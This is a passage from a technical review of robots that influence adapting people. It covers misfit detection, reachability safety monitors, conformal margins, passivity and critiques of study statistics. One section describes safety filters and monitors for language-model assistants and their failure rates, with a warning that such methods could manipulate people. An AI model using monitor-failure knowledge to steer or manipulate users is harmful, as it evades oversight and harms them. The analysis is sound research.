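| Nikolaidis and colleagues | the person's mode | designers, apart from the value of α |
| Tian and colleagues | what the person believes about the robot | recordings of 12 people |
| Sagheb and colleagues, simulated highway | whether the driver leads or follows | designers |
| Sagheb and colleagues, drone | the person's estimate of the robot's reward | designers |
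| Mun and colleagues | the driver's view of the car | designers |

Even Tian and colleagues, who learn the rule from data, choose beforehand what the person is learning about.

In the highway simulation, Sagheb and colleagues programmed the driver to begin as the follower and to take the lead once the car had merged in more than three of the last six encounters. If the car merges in exactly three of every six, the driver never takes the lead. The slow dynamics g_l take only the present state, actions and φ as inputs, so they can reproduce this rule only if the designers also store the last six encounters in the state. A φ whose only values are "leads" and "follows" cannot record them.

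The simulated driver returns to following after a crash. A planner with an exact model of this rule would predict that a collision restores its influence, and only the penalty for crashing would count against causing one. Real drivers might instead avoid driverless cars, or sue. A rule that seems harmless in a simulator can lead to dangerous behaviour once a planner optimises over it.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the robot in front of them. A driver may hear from a friend that these cars always stop, or have a bad experience with another company's car. The equations have no input for either event, although a designer could add a random change in φ, as BAIT does. The rule g_l might also change, which would require a third variable that changes even more slowly than φ.

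Learning g_l from data would reduce the guesswork, but the slow variable changes too rarely to provide much data. A driver reveals something about their strategy in each of 36 encounters, but their rule for reacting to the car may change only once in that time. An engineer would have to follow many drivers for long enough to record that change.

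## Safety when the person fits none of the models

Misfit occurs when no model in the family describes the person well. A safe controller has to detect misfit and have a fallback for it.

### How a belief hides misfit

Suppose three models of a driver start with equal probabilities, and the driver then does something that has a likelihood of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.0005 under the respective models. Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by their sum, 0.0035, so the new beliefs are 29%, 57% and 14%. Likelihoods of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 would produce the same beliefs, although in that case one of the models predicted the behaviour well. A small sum is evidence that none of the models fits the driver, but the new beliefs don't reflect this because the rule divides by the sum.

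More data can make the problem worse. If the driver does the same thing five times, the controller's belief in the second model reaches 97%, even though the probability of that action under the model was only one in 500 each time.

The controller should raise an alarm when the data are much less probable than they would be if the model were right. A small sum isn't enough to show this, because ten independent observations that each had a probability of one half have a joint probability of about 0.001 even if the model is right. One practical test is to add a model that makes no specific prediction and see whether it fits the data better than the others.

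### Confidence in the whole family

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for a robot to estimate whether any of its hypotheses is correct, as well as which one fits best. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things people may care about doesn't include distance from the table. An ordinary belief update would attribute the push to whichever listed preference fitted it best, even if none fitted well.

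Their robot estimates the rationality parameter β, again as a measure of how well the model explains the person, jointly with the person's preference, θ:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(a_H | s, a_R; θ, β) b(θ, β)

If some θ explains the person's actions well, the probability moves to high values of β. If low values of β are the most probable for every θ, no θ in the family explains the person's actions.

On the ramp, suppose a driver can brake, hold speed, accelerate or change lane. A polite driver gets a reward of 2 for braking, a hurried driver gets 2 for accelerating, and each gets 0 for any other action. The controller's models use either β = 0, which gives every action a probability of 25%, or β = 2, which gives the preferred action 95% and each of the others 1.7%. All four combinations of driver type and β start out equally likely.

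If the driver brakes, the probability of β = 2 rises from 50% to 66%, and nearly all of that 66% is on the polite driver. If the driver changes lane, the probability of β = 2 falls to 6.5%, and a second lane change lowers it to 0.5%. The polite and hurried drivers remain equally likely after both lane changes, so a belief over those two types alone would have stayed at 50-50 and shown no sign of a problem.

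A person who fits none of the models can also appear to fit one of them. A driver who brakes for a pothole does exactly what a polite driver would do, so the car wrongly becomes more confident that the driver is polite. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a misfit for slight noise, and that this becomes more likely as its set of models becomes more expressive. Exposing the error then takes much more data, because each action may fit some model even though no model fits them all.

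Their method also assumes that people don't consider how the robot will react to them. That is reasonable for someone correcting a robot arm, but much less so for a driver competing for a gap in traffic.

### The backward reachable tube

When confidence is low, the controller can stop relying on predictions and guard against a wide range of human actions. To do this, it needs to know from which states it can still avoid a collision. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which some allowed human action can force a collision within a given time, whatever the robot does.

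Write ℓ(x) for the distance between the cars in state x, with zero or less meaning a collision, and U for the set of allowed human actions. The controller works backwards from the end of the time horizon with

V(x) = the smaller of ℓ(x) and [max over a_R, min over a_H in U, of V(x′)]

where x′ is the next state. V is therefore the smallest distance that will occur if the robot does its best and the person does their worst. The tube contains every state in which V is zero or less.

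The choice of U largely determines how cautious the robot is. Suppose the car has just merged, and the driver behind is going 3 metres per second faster. The car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, neither vehicle can change lane, and the horizon is two seconds.

| Driver's highest allowed acceleration | Gaps inside the tube |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | up to 10 m |
| 1 m/s² | up to 4 m |
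| −1 m/s² (the driver must brake) | up to 1.5 m |

The car needs a gap of more than 10 metres if it allows for anything the driver can physically do, but only 2 metres if it relies on a model that predicts the driver will brake. Adding actions to U never shrinks the tube.

A safety monitor leaves the planner in control outside the tube. At the tube's edge, a safety controller takes over and chooses the action that keeps V as high as possible. The monitor intervenes only when the worst case is about to become unavoidable, whereas the worst-case planner in the merging example based its whole plan on the worst response.

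### Narrowing the tube when a model fits

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, adjust U during the encounter. Their monitor repeats four steps:

1. It computes how the driver would behave as the leader and as the follower in a Stackelberg game, and updates a joint belief over the two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20).
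2. It averages over that belief to get a probability for each of a list of possible trajectories for the next two seconds.
3. It discards every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. It takes the highest and lowest controls in the remaining trajectories as the limits of U, and looks up the matching tube in a bank computed in advance.

If the driver plays the game as predicted, a few trajectories have most of the probability, and both U and the tube shrink. If the driver does something else, β falls and the probabilities even out. More trajectories then pass the threshold, until U approaches everything the driver could physically do. The threshold has to be set according to the number of trajectories. With 500 equally likely trajectories, each has a probability of 0.002 and all of them pass, but with 2,000, each has a probability of 0.0005 and none pass.

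Tian and colleagues simulated a car merging into a roundabout, with 20 encounters for each kind of driver. The distracted driver, who is outside the game model, used constant controls and ignored the car. The override rate measures how often the safety controller took over.

| Driver | Safety monitor | Collisions | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game | Full tube | 0% | 23.3 |
| Plays the game | Adjusted tube | 0% | 4.7 |
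| Plays the game | Adjusted, but assumes that drivers ignore the car | 0% | 24.7 |
| Distracted | Full tube | 0% | 42.1 |
| Distracted | Adjusted tube | 0% | 41.7 |
| Distracted | Adjusted, without the confidence term | 25% | 11.3 |

Without the confidence term, the monitor could only decide whether the distracted driver was leading or following. It narrowed U accordingly, and the driver's real controls fell outside U. With the term, the monitor intervened almost as often as one that used the full tube. The game model also mattered, because a monitor that assumed drivers ignore the car never gained confidence in a cooperative driver and so intervened about as often as with the full tube.

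Even with no collisions in 20 encounters, the true collision rate could be as high as about 14%. The distracted driver was also an easy case, because the behaviour didn't match the model from the beginning. A driver who yields at first and then accelerates is more dangerous. In the example above, a car that plans for an acceleration of at most 1 metre per second squared will accept a gap of 5 metres. If the driver then accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, the monitor widens the tube to 10 metres, but the car is already inside it and may have no way out.

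Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adjusted tube flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the full tube did. Even a tube built from the controls the driver went on to use was more conservative than real drivers, who routinely accept positions from which the other driver could hit them.

### SLIDE

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses a learned predictor, rather than a game, to set the limits. In its simulated task, a person and a robot arm each have to pick up one of two mugs or two bottles, and neither knows which object the other wants. The method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), gives the predictor the robot's plan for the next two seconds. The predictor returns several possible responses, each with a probability and a spread.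 SLIDE keeps the responses that are likely enough, and U covers the range of actions within them.

The robot then has to reach an object without a collision, even if a simulated opponent chooses the worst action in U. Because U depends on the plan, the robot can reach for a bottle when it predicts the person will switch to a mug. The state also includes the robot's current predictions, so the robot can account for how they will change. Tables of V are impractical for a state with 39 dimensions, so Pandya and colleagues spent 61 hours training neural networks to approximate V.

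They ran 1,000 trials of each of these combinations.

| Controller | Simulated person | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Open to influence | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Guards against every action | Open to influence | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictor that ignores the robot's plan | Open to influence | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Open to influence | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
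| SLIDE | Stubborn | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Adversarial | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was clearly faster, and the difference between 14 and 19 collisions in 1,000 trials could be due to chance. The stubborn person never changed goal. This behaviour was absent from the predictor's training data, but continuing towards the same object was usually still within U. The adversarial person always went for the robot's apparent goal, the opposite of the behaviour in the training data, and collisions doubled.

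With exact reachability analysis, the controller that guards against every action would never collide from a safe starting state. Its 1.4% collision rate suggests that the learned approximation of V is itself a source of risk. Pandya and colleagues recommend checking the approximation after training. They also suggest switching to the more cautious controller when predictions turn out to be poor. Tian and colleagues do something similar with β.

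Knowing the robot's plan narrowed U only slightly at the moments that mattered, when the person changed goal. Each of the person's two controls had a possible range of 20. On average, SLIDE allowed about 8 of that range, and the predictor that ignored the plan allowed 12.5. Around changes of goal, they allowed 12.8 and 13.7. Most of the narrowing came from periods when the person was already heading for a goal and the robot wasn't changing their mind.

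### Setting a margin from past errors

A controller can also keep a fallible predictor and add a safety margin based on its past errors. Conformal methods calculate this margin without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. If 99 past errors and the next one are equally likely to fall in any order of size, the next one has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error.

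Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, combine this idea with a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. They use

h = d² − R²

where d is the distance to the person and R is a minimum distance of 1 metre. The rate of change of h, plus h itself, must stay above a small allowance for the time between control steps. Ignoring that allowance, the robot and the person may close at up to 0.75 metres per second when they are 2 metres apart, but only 0.18 when they are 1.2 metres apart. If the robot's preferred action would break this rule, a filter replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't.

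Write B for the amount by which an action satisfies the rule. B depends on what the person does next, so the robot can compute only a prediction, B̂, and it requires B̂ to be at least λ rather than zero. The loss from a margin λ is the part of the error that it fails to cover:

L(λ) = max(0, |B − B̂| − λ)

Conformal risk control sets λ to the smallest value for which the average loss on calibration data, plus a correction for limited data, is at most a chosen α. Gonzales and colleagues give more weight to recent data. The expected loss in use is then at most α + δ, where δ measures how far conditions have shifted since calibration.

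By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/γ times its average with probability at most γ. Adding ε = (α + δ)/γ to λ therefore keeps the robot safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − γ.

The extra margin can be large. With α at 0.01, no shift and a target of 99%, ε is 1, so the robot would have to back away from anyone closer than about 1.4 metres. Gonzales and colleagues' algorithm for running the filter sets λ, but ε doesn't appear in it, so the tests may have used less margin than the theorem requires. A guarantee of 99% for each step amounts to about 45% over the 80 steps of one of their encounters, if the steps are independent.

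A neural network trained on the calibrated margins sets λ for each situation. The table gives results from 500 simulated trips through crowds that used a model of pedestrians learned from recordings.

| Method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function without a margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin set for each situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

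Varying the margin worked much better than fixing it, but the robot still broke its safety rule often. Gonzales and colleagues say the method missed its 99% target because of errors in the network. They also warn that it will perform worse if people behave differently from those in the offline data. This is likely from the start, because the recordings contain pedestrians but no robots.

### What adaptation can break

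These methods offer different guarantees, and each depends on an assumption about the person. The first three also assume that V is exact, which a neural network cannot ensure.

| Method | What it guarantees | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full tube | No collision within the horizon, from any state outside the tube | Actions stay within physical limits |
| Tian and colleagues | The same, for a smaller tube | Actions stay within the narrowed limits |
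| SLIDE | The robot reaches its goal without a collision | The predictor gives the person's next action at least a minimum probability |
| Conformal risk control | The next step is safe with a chosen probability | Prediction errors resemble those in the calibration data |

Only the assumption behind the full tube holds under almost any change in behaviour, because it depends on the physical limits of the driver's car, which don't change when the driver learns about the robot. The other assumptions can fail because drivers adapt to a robot that works well. A driver who has learned that the robot car backs off may accelerate where drivers in the training data braked, and the predictor may then give almost no probability to what the driver actually does.

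Installing the safety method can have the same effect. Gonzales and colleagues calibrate the margins while one controller moves the robot, but the finished robot uses another. As in the cursor experiments, people may respond differently to the new controller. Engineers can recalibrate on people's new behaviour, but the recalibrated robot may change that behaviour again. Margins based on recent data work only if people's behaviour changes little between rounds of data collection.

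### Physical contact

A robot that is stable on its own can start to shake when a person holds or wears it, because each one's force moves the other. For example, suppose an arm has a mass m of 2 kilograms. Its controller imitates a spring with a stiffness K of 100 newtons per metre and damping b of 20 newton-seconds per metre, and adds an integral term, which pushes harder the longer an error lasts. The arm is stable if the gain on that term is below bK/m, which is 1,000. If someone's hand adds 3 kilograms, the limit falls to bK/(m + 3), or 400, so an arm with a gain of 600 would become unstable when the person takes hold.

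A passivity condition prevents this without predicting what the person will do. In the lecture notes *Interaction Stability*, Hogan describes passivity in terms of energy. A passive system can absorb any amount, but it can give back only what it had stored at the start and what it has taken in since. If F is the force on the robot, v its velocity at the point of contact and E₀ the energy stored at the start, then at every time

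∫ F v dt ≥ −E₀

If both the robot and the limb satisfy this condition, neither can keep adding energy to a growing oscillation. For linear systems, engineers can check the condition from the robot's response to forces at different frequencies. *Compliance while resisting* (2025) models the person as a mass with damping and applies a 1988 result by Colgate and Hogan. The pair is stable as long as the robot's velocity is never more than 90 degrees out of phase with the force on it.

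People's muscles add energy, so the assumption that a person is passive, meaning that they add no energy, can't be literally true. Engineers usually treat deliberate movement as an outside force and require only that the limb's mechanical reaction to being moved is passive. This covers far more variety than a list of response models, including people who are strong or weak and people who cooperate or resist.

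Such a broad guarantee reduces performance. In the example, a controller that has to be stable with a hand of any mass can't use the integral term, because the limit on its gain approaches zero as the mass grows. If the designer knows that a hand adds at most 3 kilograms, any gain below 400 is acceptable. In *Relaxing passivity for human-robot interaction*, Buerger (2007) says that passivity often limits performance to unacceptable levels, and compares a passive controller with one that uses limited knowledge of the human limb. In *Complementary Stability and Loop Shaping for Improved Human–Robot Interaction*, Buerger and Hogan (2007) develop the second approach, which guarantees stability for any limb whose impedance (its stiffness, damping and inertia) lies within a given range.

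The range has to include what people do when startled, because they can stiffen an arm in a moment by tensing it. *A Computational Multi-Criteria Optimization Approach to Controller Design for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports that stiffness directly affects whether the coupled system is stable. *Complex Stiffness Model of Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2019) finds joint stiffness important for the stability of exoskeletons that amplify the wearer's strength. If a designer measures only relaxed volunteers, the resulting limit, like the models, will fit only some people.

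Many recent controllers keep passivity but apply it less strictly, using an energy tank, which is a running account of energy in the software. Actions that would break the passivity condition draw on the tank, and the controller blocks them when the tank is empty. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) describes separate tanks for controlling force and impedance. The exoskeleton controller in *ATP* (2026) uses one tank for tracking the desired torque and another for the software that estimates forces. If the first tank is empty and can't absorb an unexpected input of power, the controller stops tracking the torque.

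The starting level of the tank is hard to choose. With too little energy, the robot may stop helping before the task is finished. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) warns that with a great deal, the robot remains formally passive but can become "practically unstable", since the tank restricts nothing until it is empty. Ten joules is enough to move a 5-kilogram arm at 2 metres per second, so a passive robot can still hurt someone. In tests for *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026), a tank limited to 1 joule led to sudden fast movement at start-up and chattering when a person pushed the robot. The paper proposes a method without a separate tank, which increases the stiffness only with energy that the person supplies by deflecting the robot's virtual spring.

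### People's responses to AI assistants

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes applying reachability analysis to conversations with AI assistants. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no harm in itself, but the child may pick a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A safe assistant would specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start, just as a car has to brake before a collision becomes unavoidable.

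The state is now z, the assistant's internal representation of the conversation, the user and the world. The margin ℓ(z) is negative when the assistant judges that the user may have come to serious harm, and the user may take any action in a set U(z). The safety value is

V(z) = max over the assistant's policies, min over the user's allowed behaviour, of the lowest ℓ reached

Bajcsy and Fisac build a safety filter from three parts. A fallback policy pursues only safety, a monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the assistant's proposed output, and an intervention rule replaces the output if it wouldn't. They state a theorem that the conversation never enters a state the assistant regards as harmful if it starts in a safe state and the user's actions stay within U(z). The guarantee also requires the monitor to predict correctly whether the fallback will succeed.

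Choosing U(z) is harder than for a car because nothing limits a user's actions the way maximum engine power limits a car's. If U(z) lets the user do anything, almost any advice could end in harm, and the assistant could say almost nothing. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding reckless behaviour from it, such as taking a harmful action while aware of the consequences, and using language models to generate possible responses. The theorem also doesn't cover harm that the assistant fails to recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that someone could use the same methods to manipulate people.

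Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built ReGuard, a small language model trained to keep other models' actions safe. In one test, it gave a driver, played by another language model, advice in full sentences on how to steer around obstacles. One version of the driver had no particular personality, and another listened only to advice that seemed urgent. The table compares the driver alone with the driver when ReGuard gave advice only if the intended action looked dangerous.

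| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failure alone | Failure with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular personality | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Listens only if urgent | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

ReGuard learned to stress the danger to the second driver and to put the recommended action in capital letters. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering action in the prompt, so the test measured persuasion more than judgement. In a separate test, where the language model steered the vehicle itself, ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover, although the theorem requires it to recognise all of them.

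ReGuard also leaves out the minimum over the user's behaviour. Its safety value is the best result the assistant can achieve given how the world responds, and in the driving test a fixed language model supplied that response. It therefore guards against long-term consequences, but not against a user who reacts differently from the simulated one. A real driver who heard urgent warnings at 72% of steps would probably start to ignore them. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025), a thesis that covers both SLIDE and the work on language models, deals with single interactions and leaves repeated ones to later research.

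## What tests in simulation and with people show

Modelling how people change should help a robot in repeated encounters, as long as people change roughly as the model predicts. Sagheb and colleagues tested their framework on simulated people, who changed according to rules the researchers wrote, and then on real people, using a drone and a driving simulator.

### A simulated driver who takes the lead

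The first simulation ran 100 highway encounters of 120 time steps each, and the car always started ahead of the driver. The car earned reward for slowing the driver down without a collision, as in the study that showed people adapting to a leader-follower car. One version of the car used the full framework and the other used the leader-follower model.

The simulated driver took the lead after frequent merges and went back to following after a crash. With the full framework, the driver covered less distance (t(99) = −10.73), the two cars collided less often (t(99) = −16.01), and the robot car received more reward (t(99) = 14.42; all p < .001).

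The car did not know in advance how the driver would behave, but its slow variable φ had two possible values, playing first and playing second, which were exactly the roles the simulated driver switched between. The leader-follower car could not represent a driver who leads. The result therefore shows that tracking a change helps when the family of models contains the right description of it. A driver who gradually grew bolder would have been a harder test.

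### Three tasks against learned strategies

The second set of simulations compared the framework with RILI, the controller by Parekh and Losey that learns people's strategies from earlier encounters. Each of 50 simulated people met the robot 100 times in each task, and each encounter lasted ten time steps.

| Task | Fast variable z | What counts as success | Size of t(49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing a person around a circle | where the person hides | the robot traps the person | 6.5 |
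| Overtaking a car | the lane the driver moves into | the driver moves out of the way | 10.9 |
| Reaching for one of three objects | the object the person wants | the person picks the object closest to the robot | 4.4 |

The full framework succeeded more often than RILI in all three tasks (p < .001). In the reaching task, for example, the RILI robot cycled through the three objects, while the robot using the full framework often got the person to pick its preferred object.

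Both controllers received the person's position, which often revealed z, so the comparison mainly tested how well they handled φ. RILI assumes that φ stays constant, and whenever a simulated person changed rules, it had to learn the new pattern from scratch. It also learns from its own encounters how people choose strategies, whereas the full framework's solver needs a model of how people change before it can simulate them. Part of the framework's advantage may therefore come from knowledge that the designers supplied.

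### Crossing paths with a drone

In the drone study, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, and a drone flew across their path each time. The drone earned reward for flying forward quickly and lost 10 points for a collision. Each person encountered two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The leader-follower version always gave way at the same distance. The other version used the one-step approximation with a bonus for keeping people unsure of its reward, and it switched between giving way early and late.

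Sagheb and colleagues measured influence by how long the drone reversed to let the person pass. The leader-follower drone reversed for significantly longer (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001).

Reversing time depends partly on the drone's own rule for giving way. A drone that gives way only when someone is very close will reverse less, even if the person walks the same way. The unpredictable drone gave way earlier on its cautious crossings, which has the opposite effect. Because of these two effects, reversing time alone doesn't show whether people changed how they walked. Measuring how often people stopped or slowed would have been more direct.

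The study also gives little evidence that the leader-follower drone lost influence over time, the problem the new method is meant to solve. That drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the increase was not significant (t(10) = −1.45, one-sided p = .09, or about .18 with the usual two-sided test). The difference between the drones may have been there from the beginning.

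### Driving beside three controllers

The driving study is the only test of the full framework with people. Twenty people, most of them students with experience of racing games, drove on a simulated highway and through an intersection. They met each of three robot cars 30 times in each setting, or 180 encounters in all. One car used the leader-follower model, another used the same model with random noise added to its actions, and the third used the full framework. All three earned reward for slowing the human driver down.

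In both settings, people covered less distance beside the car with the full framework than beside either of the others (p < .001). That car also had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection (p < .001), but on the highway it collided about as often as the noisy car (p = .87). Sagheb and colleagues suggest that drivers have clear expectations about who goes first at an intersection, while on the highway they could weave between lanes as they repeatedly tried to pass.

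Participants found the car with the full framework harder to predict than the leader-follower car (p < .05) and the noisy car (p < .001). They also felt they had to change their own driving more.

These tests compare averages over all 30 encounters, so they don't show whether influence declined more slowly with the full framework, although the study was about long-term influence. A car that slowed people down more from the first encounter, and then lost influence at the same rate as the others, would also have had a better average. The evidence for a slower decline comes from plots and example encounters, such as one in which the car still crossed the intersection ahead of the participant at the end.

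### Counting people or counting encounters

A test's degrees of freedom (the number in brackets after t, or the second number after F) reflect how many independent results it assumes. A paired test on 11 people has 10. The drone test had 327, and the tests of driving behaviour had 599, one less than the 600 encounters from 20 people with 30 each. The driving tests treated each encounter as if it involved a different person. The tests of the survey answers had 19, which is right for 20 people. The 327 is also puzzling because 11 people with 25 crossings per drone give only 275 pairs.

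Statisticians call this pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives the example of ten rats in two groups, each tested on three days. A t of 2.1 has a p-value of .045 if the analyst counts all 30 measurements, but .069 if the analyst counts the rats. In *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) compared two groups of mice by the size of 354 nerve cells. There the p-value rose more, from .024 to .12, when they averaged the cells from each of the nine mice. As *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* explains, the error matters when researchers want to draw conclusions beyond the subjects they measured, as they do here.

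How much it matters depends on ρ, the correlation between results from the same person. If some people are always easier to slow down with one controller than with another, ρ is high, and further encounters with them add little information. For 30 encounters per person, a rough correction is to divide F by 1 + 29ρ and compare the result with the 5% threshold for 19 degrees of freedom, which is about 4.4. The table applies this correction to the published values, with two guesses for ρ.

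| Measure | Published F | F if ρ = 0.1 | F if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance covered | 97.7 | 25.1 | 10.1 |
| Highway, robot's reward | 21.0 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Highway, collisions | 8.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Intersection, distance covered | 25.9 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Intersection, robot's reward | 19.8 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Intersection, collisions | 75.2 | 19.3 | 7.8 |

With a correlation of 0.1, only the difference in highway collisions stops being significant. With 0.3, only two of the six results remain significant, the distance covered on the highway and the collisions at the intersection. The correction treats each F as a comparison between two controllers, because the published tests have 1 as their first degree of freedom. A test of three controllers would normally have 2, so the corrected figures are approximate. Averaging each person's encounters before running the tests would show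 which differences are significant.

The drone result is more robust. Assuming each person made the same number of crossings, t would still be about 2.3, and p just under .05, even if all of a person's crossings had shown the same difference between the drones. Participants in both studies were also similar to one another. Ten of the 11 people in the drone study and 16 of the 20 drivers were men, mostly in their early twenties.

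### BAIT in simulation

Mun and colleagues tested BAIT on repeated lane merges in three modes: trust, influence, and an adaptive mode that switches between them. The simulation ran 20 merges in a row with each of 30 simulated drivers, whose view of the car carried over from one merge to the next. It also included a plain leader-follower car and one with an entropy bonus.

Drivers made much less progress beside the two cars that aimed to be unpredictable, which means they yielded more to those cars. Their average progress was 1,534 with BAIT's influence mode and 1,958 with its trust mode. Progress with the adaptive mode fell between the two and differed significantly from both. The paper's introduction says that BAIT sustains higher task performance than controllers that pursue only influence, but by this measure the adaptive mode did worse than those controllers.

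The particle filter that estimates the driver's view of the car worked well in simulation, where the true values were available. For real drivers, Mun and colleagues had to calculate the "true" values afterwards from the recorded driving, using many of the same assumptions as the filter, including the link between a driver's view of the car and their strategy. The filter's estimates agreed closely with these values, but this is weak evidence that they matched what drivers thought. Predictions of where they would drive are a better check, because researchers can measure a car's position directly. At the end of the planning horizon, these predictions were 13% to 18% further off for real drivers than for simulated ones.

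### BAIT with people and on real vehicles

Thirty people then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive beside each of BAIT's three modes for 20 merges, and rated each mode from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| Mode | Trust | Comfort | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People made the most progress in the trust mode, and their progress increased as the merges went on. The adaptive mode held them back significantly more than the trust mode did (p < .01), and did not differ significantly from the influence mode (p = .811). People also trusted the adaptive mode significantly more than the influence mode (p = .0128, against a threshold of .0167). So with real drivers, unlike simulated ones, switching between modes seemed to reduce influence only a little.

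Mun and colleagues say that the adaptive mode preserves trust, but the median rating of 3 is still below the middle of the scale, and people were as tense beside the adaptive car as beside the one that pursued only influence. The study compares BAIT with its own influence mode. It left out both leader-follower cars, so participants did not rate the earlier controllers that the paper criticises as erratic.

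The last test used the adaptive mode on a small electric vehicle, which merged ten times ahead of another vehicle with a human driver. The controller ran in real time on board, which is evidence that the method is fast enough for a real vehicle. The driver consistently yielded, but no other controller was tested for comparison, so it is unclear whether the driver yielded because of BAIT or would have yielded to any car that moved over.

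### Modelling people or surprising them?

Unlike the leader-follower car, the successful controllers model how people change, and their own behavior is hard to predict. If this unpredictability explains the results, a designer could get the same influence from a much simpler controller.

The random noise in the driving study is a weak test of this. The noisy car had no model of change and was meant to be less predictable, and it did worse than the car with the full framework. But participants found it the easier of the two to predict, so the noise did not create the same uncertainty. A driver can ignore some wobble in a car's steering and still be sure that the car is about to merge.

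Some of the simulations suggest that an elaborate model of the person adds little. In the BAIT simulation, the leader-follower car with an entropy bonus had as much influence as BAIT's influence mode (p = 1.000), although it lacks BAIT's two-layer filter and has only a rudimentary model of how the driver's belief changes.

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* tested the entropy bonus on five kinds of simulated driver. One expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three encounters, and one inferred whether the car would make room. The other three did not learn about the car. One imitated participants from the earlier driving study in their first four encounters, another imitated them in their last four, and the third followed the leader-follower model.

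The car with the entropy bonus held back all five kinds of driver more than the plain leader-follower car or a noisy version of it did. Three of the five kinds never learned, so a better forecast of how they would change can't explain the result for them. The car may have behaved in ways that those drivers' fixed rules didn't suit, or it may have got in their way more effectively.

To separate predictability from assertiveness, Mun and colleagues built a variant of BAIT meant to be assertive but transparent, so that drivers would know it was going to push in. Drivers made about as much progress beside this variant (1,963) as beside the trust mode (1,958), and more than beside the influence mode (1,534). The paper concludes that influence depends on predictability, not on what the driver expects the car to do.

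However, the simulated driver's rules largely guaranteed this result. Mun and colleagues made the driver more cautious when the entropy of the driver's belief was above 0.75 bits, meaning that the driver thought the car had between about a 21% and a 79% chance of giving way. If the entropy stayed below 0.70 bits for six steps, the driver became aggressive. This second rule applies equally to a driver who is sure that the car will give way and one who is sure that it will cut in. A real driver who is 90% sure that a car will cut in may well brake.

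The variant may not have been very assertive either. Like the trust mode, it mostly rewards being predictable. With the same weights, the car's cost is 0.20 when a driver is 90% sure that it will push in, and 0.28 when a driver is 90% sure that it will give way. A car that seems polite at first could therefore lower its cost by becoming more reliably polite.

An experiment with people suggests the opposite. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played an online game in which they met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge 20 times. The car that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds they took, so they earned more by forcing the other car to back off.

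For 18 players, the car always backed off to avoid a collision, and those who discovered this tended to exploit it at every opportunity. For 37 others, the car honked when a player forced it off the bridge, then blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds in the next round. If the player then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating. Most of these players stopped forcing the car off the bridge after a few rounds, and 85% called its behaviour fair, compared with 91% for the car that always backed off.

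This car kept its influence because people could learn its rule. Sagheb and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that robots quickly lose influence, but only the cautious version of the car did. Cooper and colleagues did not separate the effect of the horn from that of the penalty. The tactic would also be hard to use in traffic, since a car that blocks a real bridge delays everyone behind it.

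Being predictable also has a theoretical advantage. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated leader-follower games in which the follower infers the leader's strategy from its past actions. A pedestrian, for example, might judge a car by how often it has stopped so far. If the leader chooses at random, the follower's estimate is rough at first, and the leader can lose reward because the follower responds to the wrong strategy. This loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k over k encounters, so halving the bound takes four times as many encounters. A leader that always does the same thing has no such loss after the first encounter.

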